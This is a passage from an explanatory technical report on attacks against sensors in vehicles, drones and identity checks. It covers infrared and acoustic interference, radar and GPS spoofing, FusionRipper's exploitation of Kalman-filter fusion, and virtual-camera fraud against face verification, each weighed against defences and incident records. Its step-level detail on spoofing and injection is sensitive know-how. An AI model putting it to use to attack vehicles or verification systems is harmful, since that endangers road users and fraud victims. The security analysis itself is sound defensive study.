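A filter that blocks near-infrared light prevents the attack, and many ordinary cameras have one. But *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) points out that infrared vision helps vehicles detect lane markings, and that fitting filters to every camera in a large fleet would be costly. In the same paper's tests, covering signs with infrared-absorbing film made them considerably harder to recognise in natural light. Kühr and colleagues also propose software to detect the unusual colours infrared light leaves in an image. Neither a filter nor this software would necessarily stop the visible-light version of the display they built, although passers-by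 could see it.

### Sound against gyroscopes and accelerometers

Drones and phones use gyroscopes to measure rotation and accelerometers to measure changes in speed. Both rely on the movement of microscopic parts inside them. These parts have a resonant frequency at which even a modest sound makes them vibrate strongly, and the electronics can register that vibration as movement of the whole device.

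False motion-sensor readings matter most for drones, which constantly adjust their motors to stay level. According to Zhang and colleagues, the open-source autopilot PX4 runs its lowest-level control loop 400 times a second, and such loops depend heavily on motion sensors. If a level drone's gyroscope falsely reports a tilt to the left, the motors correct for it and tilt the drone to the right.

Xiao and colleagues report that drone flight controllers are immune to most sound-induced oscillations faster than about 5 Hz. A slow or constant error is more dangerous, and aliasing can produce one from a high-pitched tone. Such errors also accumulate. A gyroscope that wrongly reports a steady rotation of 2 degrees per second puts the estimated heading off by 20 degrees after 10 seconds, unless another sensor corrects it. A constant accelerometer error of 0.1 metres per second squared puts the estimated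 position off by 5 metres over the same period.

An attacker has to know the target's resonant frequency and can find it by testing an identical sensor. But mounting a sensor on a circuit board can introduce new resonances, so results from a loose component may not apply to the finished drone. The longest range that Xiao and colleagues found for an acoustic attack on motion sensors was 7.7 metres, and attackers typically need an amplifier that is awkward to carry. A drone passing high overhead would be very hard to reach. Xiao and colleagues suggest that an attacker might make the drone's own motors produce the sound, but only as an idea for research.

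Soundproofing weakens the signal but adds size and weight. A second motion sensor with a different resonant frequency can expose the false reading, but adding one means redesigning the circuit board and the control software. As a cheaper alternative, Xiao and colleagues propose a single accelerometer with several sensing elements that resonate at different frequencies, so that at least one keeps working. Software can also compare the sensor's readings with the movement predicted from the motor commands. This can detect large discrepancies, but a gradual error that resembles wind would probably be harder to catch.

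### Sound that blurs a camera's image

Some cameras contain motion sensors too. An image stabiliser uses a gyroscope to measure how the camera shakes, then moves the lens or image sensor the opposite way to cancel the movement. Xiao and colleagues describe how sound can make the gyroscope report a shake when the camera is still, so that the stabiliser moves the lens or image sensor anyway and blurs the picture.

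An object detector may miss a blurred object or mistake it for something else. Random blur doesn't reliably cause these errors, because detectors tolerate a fair amount of it. Researchers have therefore searched for sounds that blur the image in a way that causes a particular error, sometimes with methods that need only the detector's outputs. They have also designed printed patches that mislead a detector only while sound is blurring the camera's image. Such a patch could stay on a wall unnoticed until the attacker played the sound.

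Turning the stabiliser off prevents this attack, but on a moving vehicle it brings back the blur that the stabiliser reduces. Better acoustic shielding would let the stabiliser stay on, although engineers would have to test the shielding against a wide range of frequencies.

### Imitated radar signals

Radar might still detect a pedestrian whom a laser has erased from the lidar data. Spoofing radar is more like spoofing lidar than like the acoustic and infrared attacks, because the attacker sends the kind of radio waves the radar is designed to receive.

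A typical vehicle radar transmits a chirp, a radio signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency, and the difference reveals the distance:

distance = speed of light × frequency difference / (2 × rate at which the chirp rises).

Suppose the chirp's frequency rises by 20 MHz every microsecond. The echo from a car 30 metres away takes 0.2 microseconds to return, by which time the radar is transmitting at a frequency 4 MHz above the echo's. An imitation chirp that arrives 0.1 microseconds after the real echo gives a difference of 6 MHz, so the radar reports a second car at 45 metres. The radar works out speed from small shifts between the echoes of successive chirps, so an attacker who controls those shifts can make the false car appear to approach or brake.

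An attacker can hide a real object from radar by spreading false energy over nearby distances. Radar software usually reports an echo only if it stands out from the signal level around it, and the false energy can raise that level until the real echo no longer stands out. To make an object appear to move, the attacker can hide its echo this way and add a false one elsewhere. The attacker could also start with a false echo on top of the real one, make it stronger, and gradually shift it away so that the tracking software follows the false echo.

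Radar antennas receive signals over a wide angle, so the attacker does not have to aim as precisely as with a laser. Timing is harder, because an error of 0.1 microseconds moves the false object by 15 metres, and the attacker's signal must also closely match the radar's chirp. A device that records each chirp and sends it back avoids both problems, but the false object always appears farther away than the device, as it does with a copied lidar pulse.

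Radars can vary their chirps unpredictably, which defeats an attacker who has to guess the next one but not a device that copies each chirp as it arrives. Software can also check that an object's speed agrees with the change in its distance. This catches careless forgeries, but an attacker who controls both values can make them agree. This analysis is based on how a radar calculates distance and speed, so it shows that the attacks are physically possible but not how often they would succeed against a particular vehicle on the road.

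### Virtual cameras in face recognition

Banks and government services often ask users to prove their identity by filming their face with a phone. Because the attacker owns the phone, he can use a virtual camera to feed the app a prepared video, without having to disturb the real camera with light or sound. The face-matching model then correctly matches the face in the video.

MITRE describes an attack on the Chinese tax system in an ATLAS case study. Two people bought personal details and high-resolution face photographs on an online black market and registered accounts in the victims' names. They turned the photographs into videos with realistic details such as blinking, then used a virtual camera on modified phones to feed the videos to the tax system's identity check. Once they had access, they issued invoices through a shell company.

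MITRE's case study reports that the pair "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million", but press reports do not support that wording. According to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, Shanghai prosecutors valued the fake invoices at 500 million yuan, which ID Tech converts to about $76.2 million. This is the total written on the invoices, and a seller earns only what the buyer pays for a fake invoice. The South China Morning Post and The Star (2021) put the fraudsters' gains at "millions of yuan", but both rely on the same Chinese newspaper report, so they are not independent evidence. There is good evidence for the attack and the rough value of the invoices, but not for a loss of $77 million.

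Later cases suggest that the method has become easier to use. ATLAS includes ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals that generates fake identity documents and matching selfie videos. It also includes an exercise in which testers at iProov, a company that sells face verification, replaced the live feed with a face swap before the video reached the checks that look for a living person (Mobile ID World, *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC*). iProov (2025) reports that some virtual cameras now run with ordinary app permissions on unmodified phones. iPhones have been harder to attack, and a tool that Biometric Update described in September 2025 still required an iPhone with Apple's security restrictions removed.

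Figures on how often injection attacks happen come mainly from iProov, which profits from concern about them, and are hard to interpret. Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attack surge spreads to iOS* cites iProov's 2026 report for a 741% rise in injection attacks overall, while The Paypers applies the same figure to iOS alone. The Paypers also gives iOS increases of 14% for the first half of 2025 and 1,151% for the second. These would combine to 741% for the year if about 64% of the previous year's iOS attacks had come in its second half, so The Paypers' version is at least arithmetically plausible. The percentages in both articles don't show how many attacks there were, and a large percentage rise from a small base may still mean few attacks.

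Apps can refuse to run on modified phones, but some virtual cameras work without modifying the phone. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise virtual cameras from metadata about how the camera behaves during a session, without examining the face. They report that it identifies injected video effectively. A convincing deepfake would not by itself defeat such a check, but someone who controls the phone may be able to falsify the metadata too.

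### What the attacker needs

The table compares what the attacks require. The distances for sound and infrared light are the longest in the experiments above, not physical limits.

| Attack | Distance and aim | Equipment | Knowledge of the target | Defence and its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding a camera | Over 10 m; beam must stay on the lens | Laser, with a fixed mount at long range | None about the sensor | Second type of sensor; expensive |
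| Stripes on a road sign | Light near the sign; no need to aim at the car | LED and vehicle tracker | Camera specifications and recognition network | Camera that exposes all rows at once; costs more |
| Infrared display | Up to 20 m between camera and sign | Spinning LED display on the sign | Whether the camera blocks infrared; the classifier's answers | Infrared filter; loses infrared vision |
| Sound on motion sensors | Up to 7.7 m; sound must reach the device | Speaker and amplifier | Resonant frequency | Sensors with different resonances; requires redesign |
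| Imitated radar | Within radio range; broad aim but exact timing | Radio receiver and transmitter | Shape and timing of the chirp | Unpredictable chirps; a copying device can follow them |
| Virtual camera | Any distance; no aiming | Phone and software | Victim's details and photograph | Checks on camera behaviour; attacker controls the phone |

Lasers are hard to aim at moving cars. Attacks on road signs avoid this problem, but the attacker has to visit the sign first and leave equipment that someone might find. Sound attacks leave nothing behind, but the attacker must be within a few metres of the target.

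Virtual-camera injection has the clearest record of criminal use among these attacks, partly because a fraudster can work from home, try again with another identity if the first attempt fails, and use the account for money if an attempt succeeds.

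## GPS jamming and spoofing

Interference with satellite navigation affects civilian aircraft and ships every day. Armed forces broadcast jamming and false signals against drones and military aircraft, and nearby airliners receive them too. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) cites an estimate of around 900 affected flights a day. Most of the known harm involves conventional navigation equipment, and there is much less evidence that false positions cause harm through a machine-learning component.

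### How a receiver calculates position and time

Each satellite broadcasts a signal that includes the time of transmission and the data needed to calculate where the satellite was. The receiver notes the arrival time on its own clock and calculates

measured distance = speed of light × (arrival time − transmission time).

A signal that takes 0.07 seconds has travelled about 21,000 kilometres. The receiver's clock is far less accurate than the atomic clocks on the satellites, and an error of one microsecond changes the result by 300 metres. But the same clock error affects every satellite's distance equally, so

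measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error.

This leaves four unknowns, the receiver's three coordinates and its clock error, so the receiver needs signals from at least four satellites. Solving for the clock error also gives the receiver very accurate time, which is why many computers and communication networks set their clocks by GPS.

An attacker who spoofs GPS signals can falsify the time, the position or both. If the attacker delays every signal by the same amount, the receiver calculates the right position but the wrong time. Delaying the signals by different amounts changes the position as well.

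Jamming works because GPS signals are so weak. Hunt compares their strength to that of a couple of light bulbs, and they travel over 20,000 kilometres to reach the ground. The receiver finds each signal by matching it against the satellite's known code, and a jammer adds noise on the same frequency until the match no longer stands out. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so if a jammer 20 kilometres away transmits as strongly as a satellite, its signal arrives about a million times stronger.

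A jammed receiver usually reports that it has no position. Spoofing can be more dangerous because the receiver may not detect it, as Alnadaf (2026) notes in *Global Developments related to GNSS RFI*, prepared for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. GNSS is the general term for satellite navigation systems such as GPS, and RFI stands for radio frequency interference.

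### How false signals replace the real ones

A crude spoofer overwhelms the real signals with strong false ones, which makes the reported position jump, perhaps by several kilometres. Software can easily reject such a jump, because no car travels 5 kilometres in a second.

A gradual attack, like the carry-off attack in CAPEC, avoids a sudden jump in the reported position. The receiver starts to follow the false signals because they are stronger, and the attacker then slowly alters their timing. A drift of half a metre per second moves the reported position by 30 metres in a minute, yet each reading is consistent with the one before it. The attacker has to know the target's position throughout, which is much easier with a parked truck than with a moving one.

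ICAO's *Global Updates on GNSS RFI Matters and Proposal for Discussion* (2026) reports that a 2003 ICAO conference proposed no specific measures against spoofing, partly because the attack seemed difficult. By 2020 a basic spoofer cost $223, according to *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020), which also cited an investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events in Russia since 2016, affecting 1,311 civilian vessels. The paper traces the problem to the lack of authentication in civilian GPS, which leaves a receiver unable to verify who sent a signal.

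### What a false reading does to a Kalman filter

Self-driving cars rarely rely on GPS alone. Most combine it with inertial sensors and with lidar scans that software matches to a map, often using a Kalman filter. This is a set of equations that gives more weight to a measurement when the filter is unsure of its current estimate and the measurement is precise. In one dimension, a GPS reading changes the estimate like this:

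new estimate = old estimate + K × (GPS reading − old estimate), where K = P / (P + R).

P is the variance of the current estimate and R is the variance of the GPS reading. Variance is the square of the typical error, so an R of 1 m² means the GPS reading is typically off by about a metre.

Suppose the old estimate is correct and an attacker adds 2 metres to the GPS reading. If P is 0.04 m², then K is 0.04 / 1.04, or about 0.04, and the estimate moves by 0.08 metres. If the filter is less certain and P is 1 m², then K is 0.5 and the same false reading moves the estimate by 1 metre, about 13 times as far.

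Most such filters also test each measurement before using it. Shen and colleagues describe a common test, which in one dimension accepts a reading only if

(GPS reading − old estimate)² / (P + R) ≤ 3.841.

When P is 0.04 m², the 2-metre offset scores 3.85 and just fails the test, so a filter that uses the test might reject the reading and not move even 0.08 metres. When P is 1 m², the offset scores 2.0 and passes. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the filter more likely to accept a false reading and more responsive to it.

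The next lidar measurement should move the estimate back towards the true position. After the second case, the estimate is a metre off and its variance has fallen to 0.5 m². A lidar position with a variance of 0.01 m² would reduce the error to about 0.02 metres. If the lidar position were less certain, with a variance of 1 m², the error would still be about 0.67 metres, and the next false GPS reading would add to it.

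If the error keeps growing, the test can start to reject correct lidar positions. For example, if the variances of the estimate and the lidar position add up to 0.5 m², the filter rejects any lidar position more than about 1.4 metres from its estimate. Once the false GPS signal has pulled the estimate farther than that from the correct lidar positions, the filter treats those positions as outliers and follows the GPS signal. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

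### FusionRipper

Shen and colleagues discovered the effect in the localisation software of Baidu's Apollo, which had a reported accuracy of 0.054 metres. They first searched for the most damaging false readings an attacker could supply over 10 seconds. In 76% of the periods they tested in a real drive, even these readings moved the estimated position less than 0.895 metres sideways, the distance needed to put a car off a local road. On artificial data without sensor noise, the largest error was 0.076 metres. Combining sensors therefore usually gave good protection.

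But in 14% of the periods from the real drive, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. This was most strongly associated with uncertainty in the filter's estimate and in the lidar position, which also determine the outcome in the one-dimensional example. Ordinary sensor noise and imperfect map matching cause this uncertainty, so an attacker does not have to create it but cannot predict when it will occur.

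In their attack, FusionRipper, the attacker waits for such a period by following the car and applying a steady false offset while watching how the car moves. A car that keeps to the centre of its lane steers left if its estimated position drifts right, so a visible departure from the centre suggests that the filter is vulnerable. The attacker then increases the offset rapidly. On the Apollo drive, this combination pushed the estimate off the road in 98.0% of attempts. A steady offset alone succeeded in 14.1%, an offset that grew from the start in 10.1%, and random offsets in 3.7%.

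The main experiments used six recordings, one from Apollo in California and five from the Korean dataset KAIST Complex Urban. Four came from local roads and two from highways. Given two minutes, FusionRipper pushed the position estimate far enough for the car to leave the road in at least 97% of attempts on every recording, and far enough for it to enter the opposite lane in at least 91.3%. The average attack took about half a minute.

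These figures use the most successful settings for each recording, which the researchers found by trying many combinations. A real attacker would have to choose the settings in advance. When the researchers chose them using other recordings from the same vehicle, the average success rates were 84.2% for leaving the road and 80.7% for entering the opposite lane. These are fairer estimates, although they still assume the attacker can practise on cars of the same model.

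The researchers also assumed that the attacker can precisely control the position that the victim's receiver reports. To do this, the attacker must track the car to within centimetres, perhaps from another self-driving car, and keep the false signals as steady as real ones. When the researchers tripled the errors they expected in this process, success on the Apollo recording fell to 84.3% and 74.2%. The Korean recordings lacked the map that the lidar software needs, so the researchers gave the filter perfect lidar positions instead, which should have made the attack harder.

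Shen and colleagues did not spoof a moving car because of the cost and legal restrictions. They ran the complete Apollo system in a simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other. Their attacks on two other Kalman filters always succeeded, but those filters were so unstable that random offsets usually worked too. The evidence that production software is vulnerable therefore comes from one product, in the versions available in 2020.

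FusionRipper is good evidence that false GPS signals could endanger a vehicle containing machine learning, but the danger does not come from an error in a trained model. A Kalman filter follows fixed equations and is not learned. Apollo's obstacle detector was running during the simulated crashes, but Apollo relies on localisation, not the detector, to keep the car in its lane.

### How the error reaches other inputs

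A false position is most likely to affect a learned component through the map. For example, it can make Apollo's map filter discard a real pedestrian's lidar points. Driving software can use the map to decide where in a camera image to look for a traffic light. If the position is wrong, the light may lie outside that part of the image and never reach the classifier. A position error can also disturb predictions of where other vehicles will go.

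The effect of a GPS error depends on its size and on the type of vehicle. Zhang and colleagues report that self-driving cars rely heavily on sensor fusion because they need to know their position within the lane. Drones and ground robots often get their global position from satellite navigation or a stored map and use other sensors to track local movement. A robot whose only source of global position is GPS would have no other global position to check a gradual GPS error against.

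False GPS positions could also distort lidar data. A spinning lidar takes about a tenth of a second to complete a rotation, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in that time. Software corrects for this movement by shifting the points to where they would have appeared if the lidar had measured them all at once. If it calculates the movement from false positions, it shifts the points incorrectly and may stretch or split a pedestrian's outline.

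GPS spoofing probably would not often distort an object's outline in a lidar scan. A constant position error moves all the points together and leaves the outline intact, so the error has to change during the lidar's rotation. A drift of half a metre per second changes it by only 5 centimetres per rotation. The correction for the vehicle's motion also depends on movement over a very short time, which inertial sensors track better than GPS. In the Apollo system that Shen and colleagues tested, the inertial sensors supplied 200 readings a second and GPS supplied only one.

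During a take-over, one false reading can move the estimate a long way and cause a larger distortion. Even then, a reading that arrives once a second would disturb about one scan in ten, and tracking software may ignore a single bad scan. Altering a recorded trajectory on a computer would not show that spoofing can cause this distortion, because a radio signal might never produce that trajectory in a car with inertial sensors.

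False GPS time can misalign data from different sensors. For example, a lidar might use GPS time while a camera uses the vehicle computer's clock. If an attacker shifts GPS time by a tenth of a second, a car crossing the road at 15 metres per second appears in two positions 1.5 metres apart. Fusion software might treat it as two cars or assign low confidence to both detections. If both sensors used the same clock, the error would largely cancel out, although their timestamps would still differ from those of other systems.

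### What has happened to aircraft

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, used flight data from its members to estimate that there were 59 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022 (The Hitavada, *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern*, 2025). In another IATA database, jamming incidents rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and spoofing incidents by 193% (Engineering News, *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*).

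According to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*, a report to ICAO by Sweden and five neighbouring countries blamed Russian interference for disrupting nearly 123,000 flights from January to April 2025. That is about 1,000 a day in one region, more than the estimate of 900 a day that Hunt cites for 2026. The counts cover different periods and may use different definitions of an affected flight, so they do not show that interference has fallen.

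Official reporting is also uneven. ICAO's office for Asia and the Pacific told a meeting in 2025 that it had received no incident reports from its member states in the past year. After it asked the affected states directly, only Thailand sent compiled data, while India sent forms that the office lacked the capacity to process. Yet IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) lists the airspace around Delhi and Mumbai among the affected areas. A low number of reports from a region may therefore be a poor indication of how much interference it has.

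False GPS positions can shift an aircraft's location on the cockpit map by miles or set off a warning to pull up when there is no mountain ahead. Hunt describes pilots who silence the terrain alarm and disconnect aircraft clocks from GPS. If false alarms become routine, pilots may ignore a real one. Some equipment stays unreliable after the aircraft has left the area of interference. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes ICAO's concern about aircraft that encounter false signals before reaching the North Atlantic and whose equipment cannot recover during the flight.

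ICAO treats interference as a possible contributor to flight into terrain, collisions between aircraft and loss of control, three of the most serious types of accident. Overall accident figures have not risen sharply so far. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, a rate of 1.32 per million. This was lower than in 2024 but slightly above the five-year average of 1.27.

When GPS fails, crews can usually navigate with other equipment. On 9 November 2026, around 50 aircraft over the Netherlands lost reliable GPS for about 20 minutes. Seven of those approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport reported problems, and all seven landed safely. Dutch air traffic control considers jamming likely, but IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that nobody has established who was responsible.

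### The air ambulance crash in New Mexico

A Beech C90 King Air crashed in New Mexico on 14 May 2026 while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. All four people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* gives the sequence of events but no cause.

The aircraft took off from Roswell shortly before midnight to collect a patient from Ruidoso. Notices in the crew's flight briefing had warned of the jamming. At 00:00 the pilot reported losing GPS, and a controller began giving directions by radio. Three other aircraft also reported losing GPS. The crew had first asked for a GPS approach to the airport, then changed to one using its ground-based instrument landing system.

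Air traffic control asked the military to stop jamming, and the aircraft's position broadcasts returned to normal by about 00:07. A minute later the crew said they could see Ruidoso and continue visually, and the controller cleared them to do so. At about 00:10 a supervisor told the military it could resume jamming. Around the same time, the aircraft began to descend towards the airport, which was on the other side of the Capitan Mountains. At 00:15 the aircraft hit a mountainside at about 9,950 feet, on a clear night with no moonlight.

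The final report should follow in 2027. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told WTOP News (*Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, 2026) that losing GPS should not cause the loss of an aircraft, so there must be more to the accident. The NTSB describes jamming but does not mention a false GPS position or a machine-learning component. Military jamming complicated the flight, but investigators have not said that it caused the crash.

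### Ships in the wrong place

The war that began when the US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 brought heavy interference to nearby shipping routes. Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* reports that early 2026 had the highest concentration of maritime jamming on record. The shipping analytics company Windward counted more than 1,100 affected vessels on one day in March. Tracking maps showed some of them at airports and others at a nuclear power plant, according to RCR Wireless News' *GPS jamming attacks threaten critical sectors*. Jamming alone does not normally make a ship appear at a specific false location, so some of these vessels probably received spoofed signals.

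Ships broadcast their GPS positions to avoid collisions, and tracking companies store the broadcasts, so a false position can mislead nearby crews immediately and remain in the records long afterwards. RCR Wireless News reports that GPS interference increased both the danger to navigation and the risk of breaking compliance rules. A ship that appears to have entered Iranian territory may draw attention from an insurer or a sanctions officer even if it never went there.

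The same records could mislead a model that predicts arrival times or flags suspicious voyages. A model that flags suspicious voyages could mistake a spoofed ship for one whose crew is deliberately hiding its route. If developers trained a model on the records without removing the false positions, it might learn to treat sudden jumps in position near the Strait of Hormuz as normal. These consequences are plausible, but the wartime reports describe misplaced ships and dangerous navigation rather than errors by trained models.

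Such errors could easily go unnoticed, unlike a false terrain warning, which an airline notices at once. A company that receives a poor arrival forecast may never trace it to a spoofed position.

### Authenticating the signal

Cryptographic authentication lets a receiver check that navigation data came from a genuine satellite, because an attacker who invents a message cannot produce the right code. Shen and colleagues point out that authentication remains vulnerable to replays, in which an attacker records a genuine message and rebroadcasts it later. The code is still valid, but the delay can make the receiver miscalculate its position, which it works out from arrival times. Authentication also doesn't prevent jamming, because a receiver cannot authenticate a signal that it can't detect.

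Changing the world's receivers will take years. Alnadaf's roadmap for aviation schedules onboard interference detection for 2027 to 2029 and authentication of the main satellite signals, including those of Europe's Galileo system, from 2030. Detection equipment could check for unusually strong signals and use several antennas to measure the direction they come from. Real signals come from satellites spread across the sky, whereas those from a simple spoofer all come from one place. Shen and colleagues warn that more advanced spoofers can get around some of these checks.

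### Navigating without GPS

Inertial sensors work without radio signals, so neither jamming nor spoofing can reach them directly. Their estimates still drift. If an accelerometer is wrong by a constant amount a, then after time t

position error = ½ × a × t².

A constant accelerometer error of 0.001 metres per second squared puts the inertial position estimate off by 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. An airliner at cruising height can tolerate that, but a car would leave its lane in the first minute. If the inertial system has been using GPS to correct itself, gradual spoofing may also have shifted its position estimate before the software disconnects GPS.

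Ground-based radio aids give aircraft a position that doesn't depend on GPS, and ICAO's member states have agreed to encourage keeping enough of them in service. Using them still requires trained crews and working equipment. In New Mexico, the crew of another aircraft that lost GPS had trouble identifying a ground station and needed extra help from the controller. The NTSB also notes that both instrument approaches at Ruidoso required a local air-pressure setting for the altimeter, and that the airport's automated weather station was out of service. It does not say whether the crew could have obtained the setting another way, or whether the outage influenced their decision to fly visually.

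Satellites other than GPS can sometimes supply a position. In January 2026, spoofed GPS caused Starlink internet terminals in Iran to lose 30% to 80% of their data packets, according to Inside GNSS. Users restored their connections by switching to the position that Starlink calculated itself. A cheap GPS tracker has no second way to find its position. A second radio system may also be open to jamming.

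Shen and colleagues suggest using a camera to check whether a car is still in its lane. Many cars already have cameras that can do this, but the Apollo version the researchers examined used lane detection only to calibrate the camera. The check would have to handle worn markings and deliberate lane changes, and attackers can mislead lane detection too.

Even a perfect alarm would leave the car without a reliable position, so the car might have to stop in a motorway lane because it could not safely find the hard shoulder. A slow yard truck can stop and wait for a person much more safely, but an attacker who only wanted to halt the warehouse's work would then have succeeded.

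## Whether false sensor data survives fusion, tracking and planning

If a laser erases a worker from a truck's lidar data, the truck may still avoid hitting him. Its cameras may detect him, its software may keep tracking him for a few more scans, or its planned path may not cross his. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers from 2015 to 2025 to work out which sensor errors get through fusion, tracking and planning to change what a vehicle does. They found that many published attacks would have difficulty affecting a complete vehicle, but also that tracking and prediction software can turn a small error into a dangerous one.

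### A graph of how an error spreads

For each attack, Zhang and colleagues drew a graph of how its error spreads. Some nodes represent the attack, such as lidar spoofing. Others represent errors inside the system, such as a false detection, or physical effects, such as a collision. Each arrow between nodes has a condition that must hold before the error can spread along it. A common condition is that the lidar dominates sensor fusion. An arrow can also start from several nodes, because some attacks work only if several errors occur together, such as the camera and the lidar both missing the same person.

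Each node is also rated for precision, continuity and distance. Precision is how well the attacker controls the error. It is high if he can put a false car exactly where he wants it, and low if he can only scatter points. Continuity is how consistently the error lasts from one frame (a lidar scan or camera image) to the next. Distance is how close the false or hidden object is to the vehicle. The graph also records how far the error exceeds ordinary faults, whether the vehicle is moving, and whether the error changes over time.

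Rules keep the graphs consistent. For example, an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames can't start with a high rating for continuity, and a collision or sudden braking requires an error close to a moving vehicle.

The 90% rule may seem strict, but occasional failures matter a lot when an attack has to last. Suppose a tracker forgets a pedestrian only after five consecutive frames without a detection. If an attack hides the pedestrian in a share p of frames, and the frames are independent, then

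chance of hiding the pedestrian in five given frames = p⁵.

This is 59% when p is 0.9 but 3% when p is 0.5. The formula is a rough guide, because real failures tend to cluster and an attacker who keeps trying gets more chances.

The graphs record expert judgement rather than measurements. Two experts drew each graph separately and then resolved their disagreements. Fifteen specialists in vehicle security each checked a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. On each of six aspects, at least 90% rated the graph correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of how it handled uncertainty. The graphs can therefore show where an attack is likely to fail, but not how often it will fail there.

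### A ghost vehicle that makes a car brake

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with an attacker who spoofs lidar to create a ghost vehicle, making a real car brake hard for no reason. The error can reach the brakes by two paths.

On the direct path, the detector reports a fake vehicle just ahead and the planner brakes at once. The fake vehicle has to appear very close for this to happen, and objects less than 5 metres away are hard to fake against modern lidars and robust detectors.

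On the indirect path, the ghost appears farther away and moves. The detector reports it in several frames, and the tracker creates a track, a record of one object's position and speed over time. Prediction software then estimates where the ghost will go. If its predicted path crosses the car's, the planner may brake hard while the ghost is still some distance away.

A ghost needs to move only a little for the software to predict that it will enter the car's path. If it appears in the next lane and shifts 0.1 metres towards the car's lane in each frame, at 10 frames a second, it moves 0.5 metres in half a second, and the tracker estimates a sideways speed of 1 metre per second. Software that predicts 3 seconds ahead at constant speed adds another 3 metres. The total of 3.5 metres is roughly the width of a lane, so the ghost's predicted position is in front of the car.

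The attacker has to keep the ghost moving smoothly over many frames, and the camera data must not override the lidar data. Zhang and colleagues think existing methods can achieve the necessary spoofing. That is probably true of the old VLP-16, but Sato and colleagues could not inject a chosen pattern into the other lidars they tested.

### Why an attack on a detector may not reach the brakes

The survey includes 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, and researchers had tested only 4 of them against sensor fusion. This supports the sceptics' complaint that researchers study detectors in isolation. But the tests had not shown that the other 55 fail against fusion, and some of them might work against it too.

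Attacks also tend to become harder as the object gets closer, which is when a mistake matters most. A nearby object produces more lidar points and fills more of a camera image, so the attacker has more to falsify. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers used physical objects to hide something from a lidar at 5 metres, but this worked less well at shorter distances. Erasing an object with a flood of laser pulses may be an exception, since Sato and colleagues still hid a pedestrian from one lidar this way most of the time at 10 to 20 metres.

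Brief errors often have no effect, because trackers tolerate a few missed detections and filters that combine measurements over time correct a single bad reading. Lasting errors are much harder to cause. In an earlier study of trajectory prediction that Zhang and colleagues cite, sustaining a false prediction over six frames was substantially harder than producing one in a single frame.

Real driving software also contains rules that research prototypes leave out. Researchers have attacked a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo mostly predicts that objects will follow the lane, and it may not predict a path for an object that is barely moving. One published attack places objects around a parked car so that small detection errors make the car seem to be pulling out. According to the survey, Apollo would make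 no prediction for the parked car, so the attack would fail at the prediction stage.

Some attacks assume that the attacker has information they are unlikely to get. One proposal uses GPS spoofing to distort a vehicle's lidar data, but the attacker needs that lidar data to calculate the false positions, and a remote attacker probably wouldn't have access to it.

Many effects are also dangerous only in a particular traffic scene, which an attacker has to create or wait for. Hiding an obstacle directly ahead is dangerous in most situations, but a missed road sign, a late detection or a wrong prediction causes a collision only if another road user is in a position to collide with the vehicle at that moment. Researchers usually demonstrate sign attacks on stop signs, where the danger is obvious, and have paid less attention to other signs.

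### How tracking and prediction can make an error worse

Zhang and colleagues tested three new attack ideas on nuScenes, a public dataset of real drives. They combined BEVFusion, a detector that uses cameras and lidar, with separate programs for tracking and prediction, and used software to introduce the errors.

Apollo and Autoware use different tracking settings for different types of object, and both tend not to match a detection to a track of another type. In one test, the researchers exploited this by changing the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and dropped the car's track, along with its history. The new track contained too little data for the prediction software to use, so the system had no forecast for a vehicle that the detector had located correctly.

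This attack needs less precision than hiding the car, because the attacker did not have to make it disappear or control its apparent position. The danger depends on the planner. A planner that also checks where objects are now would still avoid the car, but might react late if the car turned towards the attacked vehicle.

Another test added an error of less than one metre to the vehicle's estimate of its own position, which shifted the apparent paths of all the surrounding vehicles. In the researchers' example, the prediction software wrongly forecast that another car would accelerate towards the vehicle, although detection and tracking were working properly. This is direct evidence that a false position can mislead a learned component. An attacker could realistically aim for an error of this size, since FusionRipper produced errors of about a metre in simulation.

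The third test delayed the lidar data by a second. All three tests show that the errors can spread from one program to the next, but Zhang and colleagues present the tests as illustrations, report no success rates, and say that judging feasibility would require real-world tests. They did not use a physical attack to produce the errors, and the recorded vehicle could not react to them. Other trackers and predictors might respond differently.

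### When one sensor outweighs the others

The survey cites benchmarks in which fusion made vehicles more robust against attacks on a single sensor. But fusion helps only if the unaffected sensors have enough influence on the result. A simple way to combine a lidar distance L with a camera distance C is to give more weight to the more accurate sensor:

fused distance = (L / V + C / W) / (1 / V + 1 / W),

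where V is the variance of the lidar measurement and W that of the camera measurement. Suppose a pedestrian is 12 metres away and an attack makes the lidar report 22 metres, while the camera correctly gives 12. If V is 0.01 m² and W is 1 m², the fused distance is 21.9 metres. The lidar gets 99% of the weight because it is normally far more accurate, and the attack does nothing to reduce that weight.

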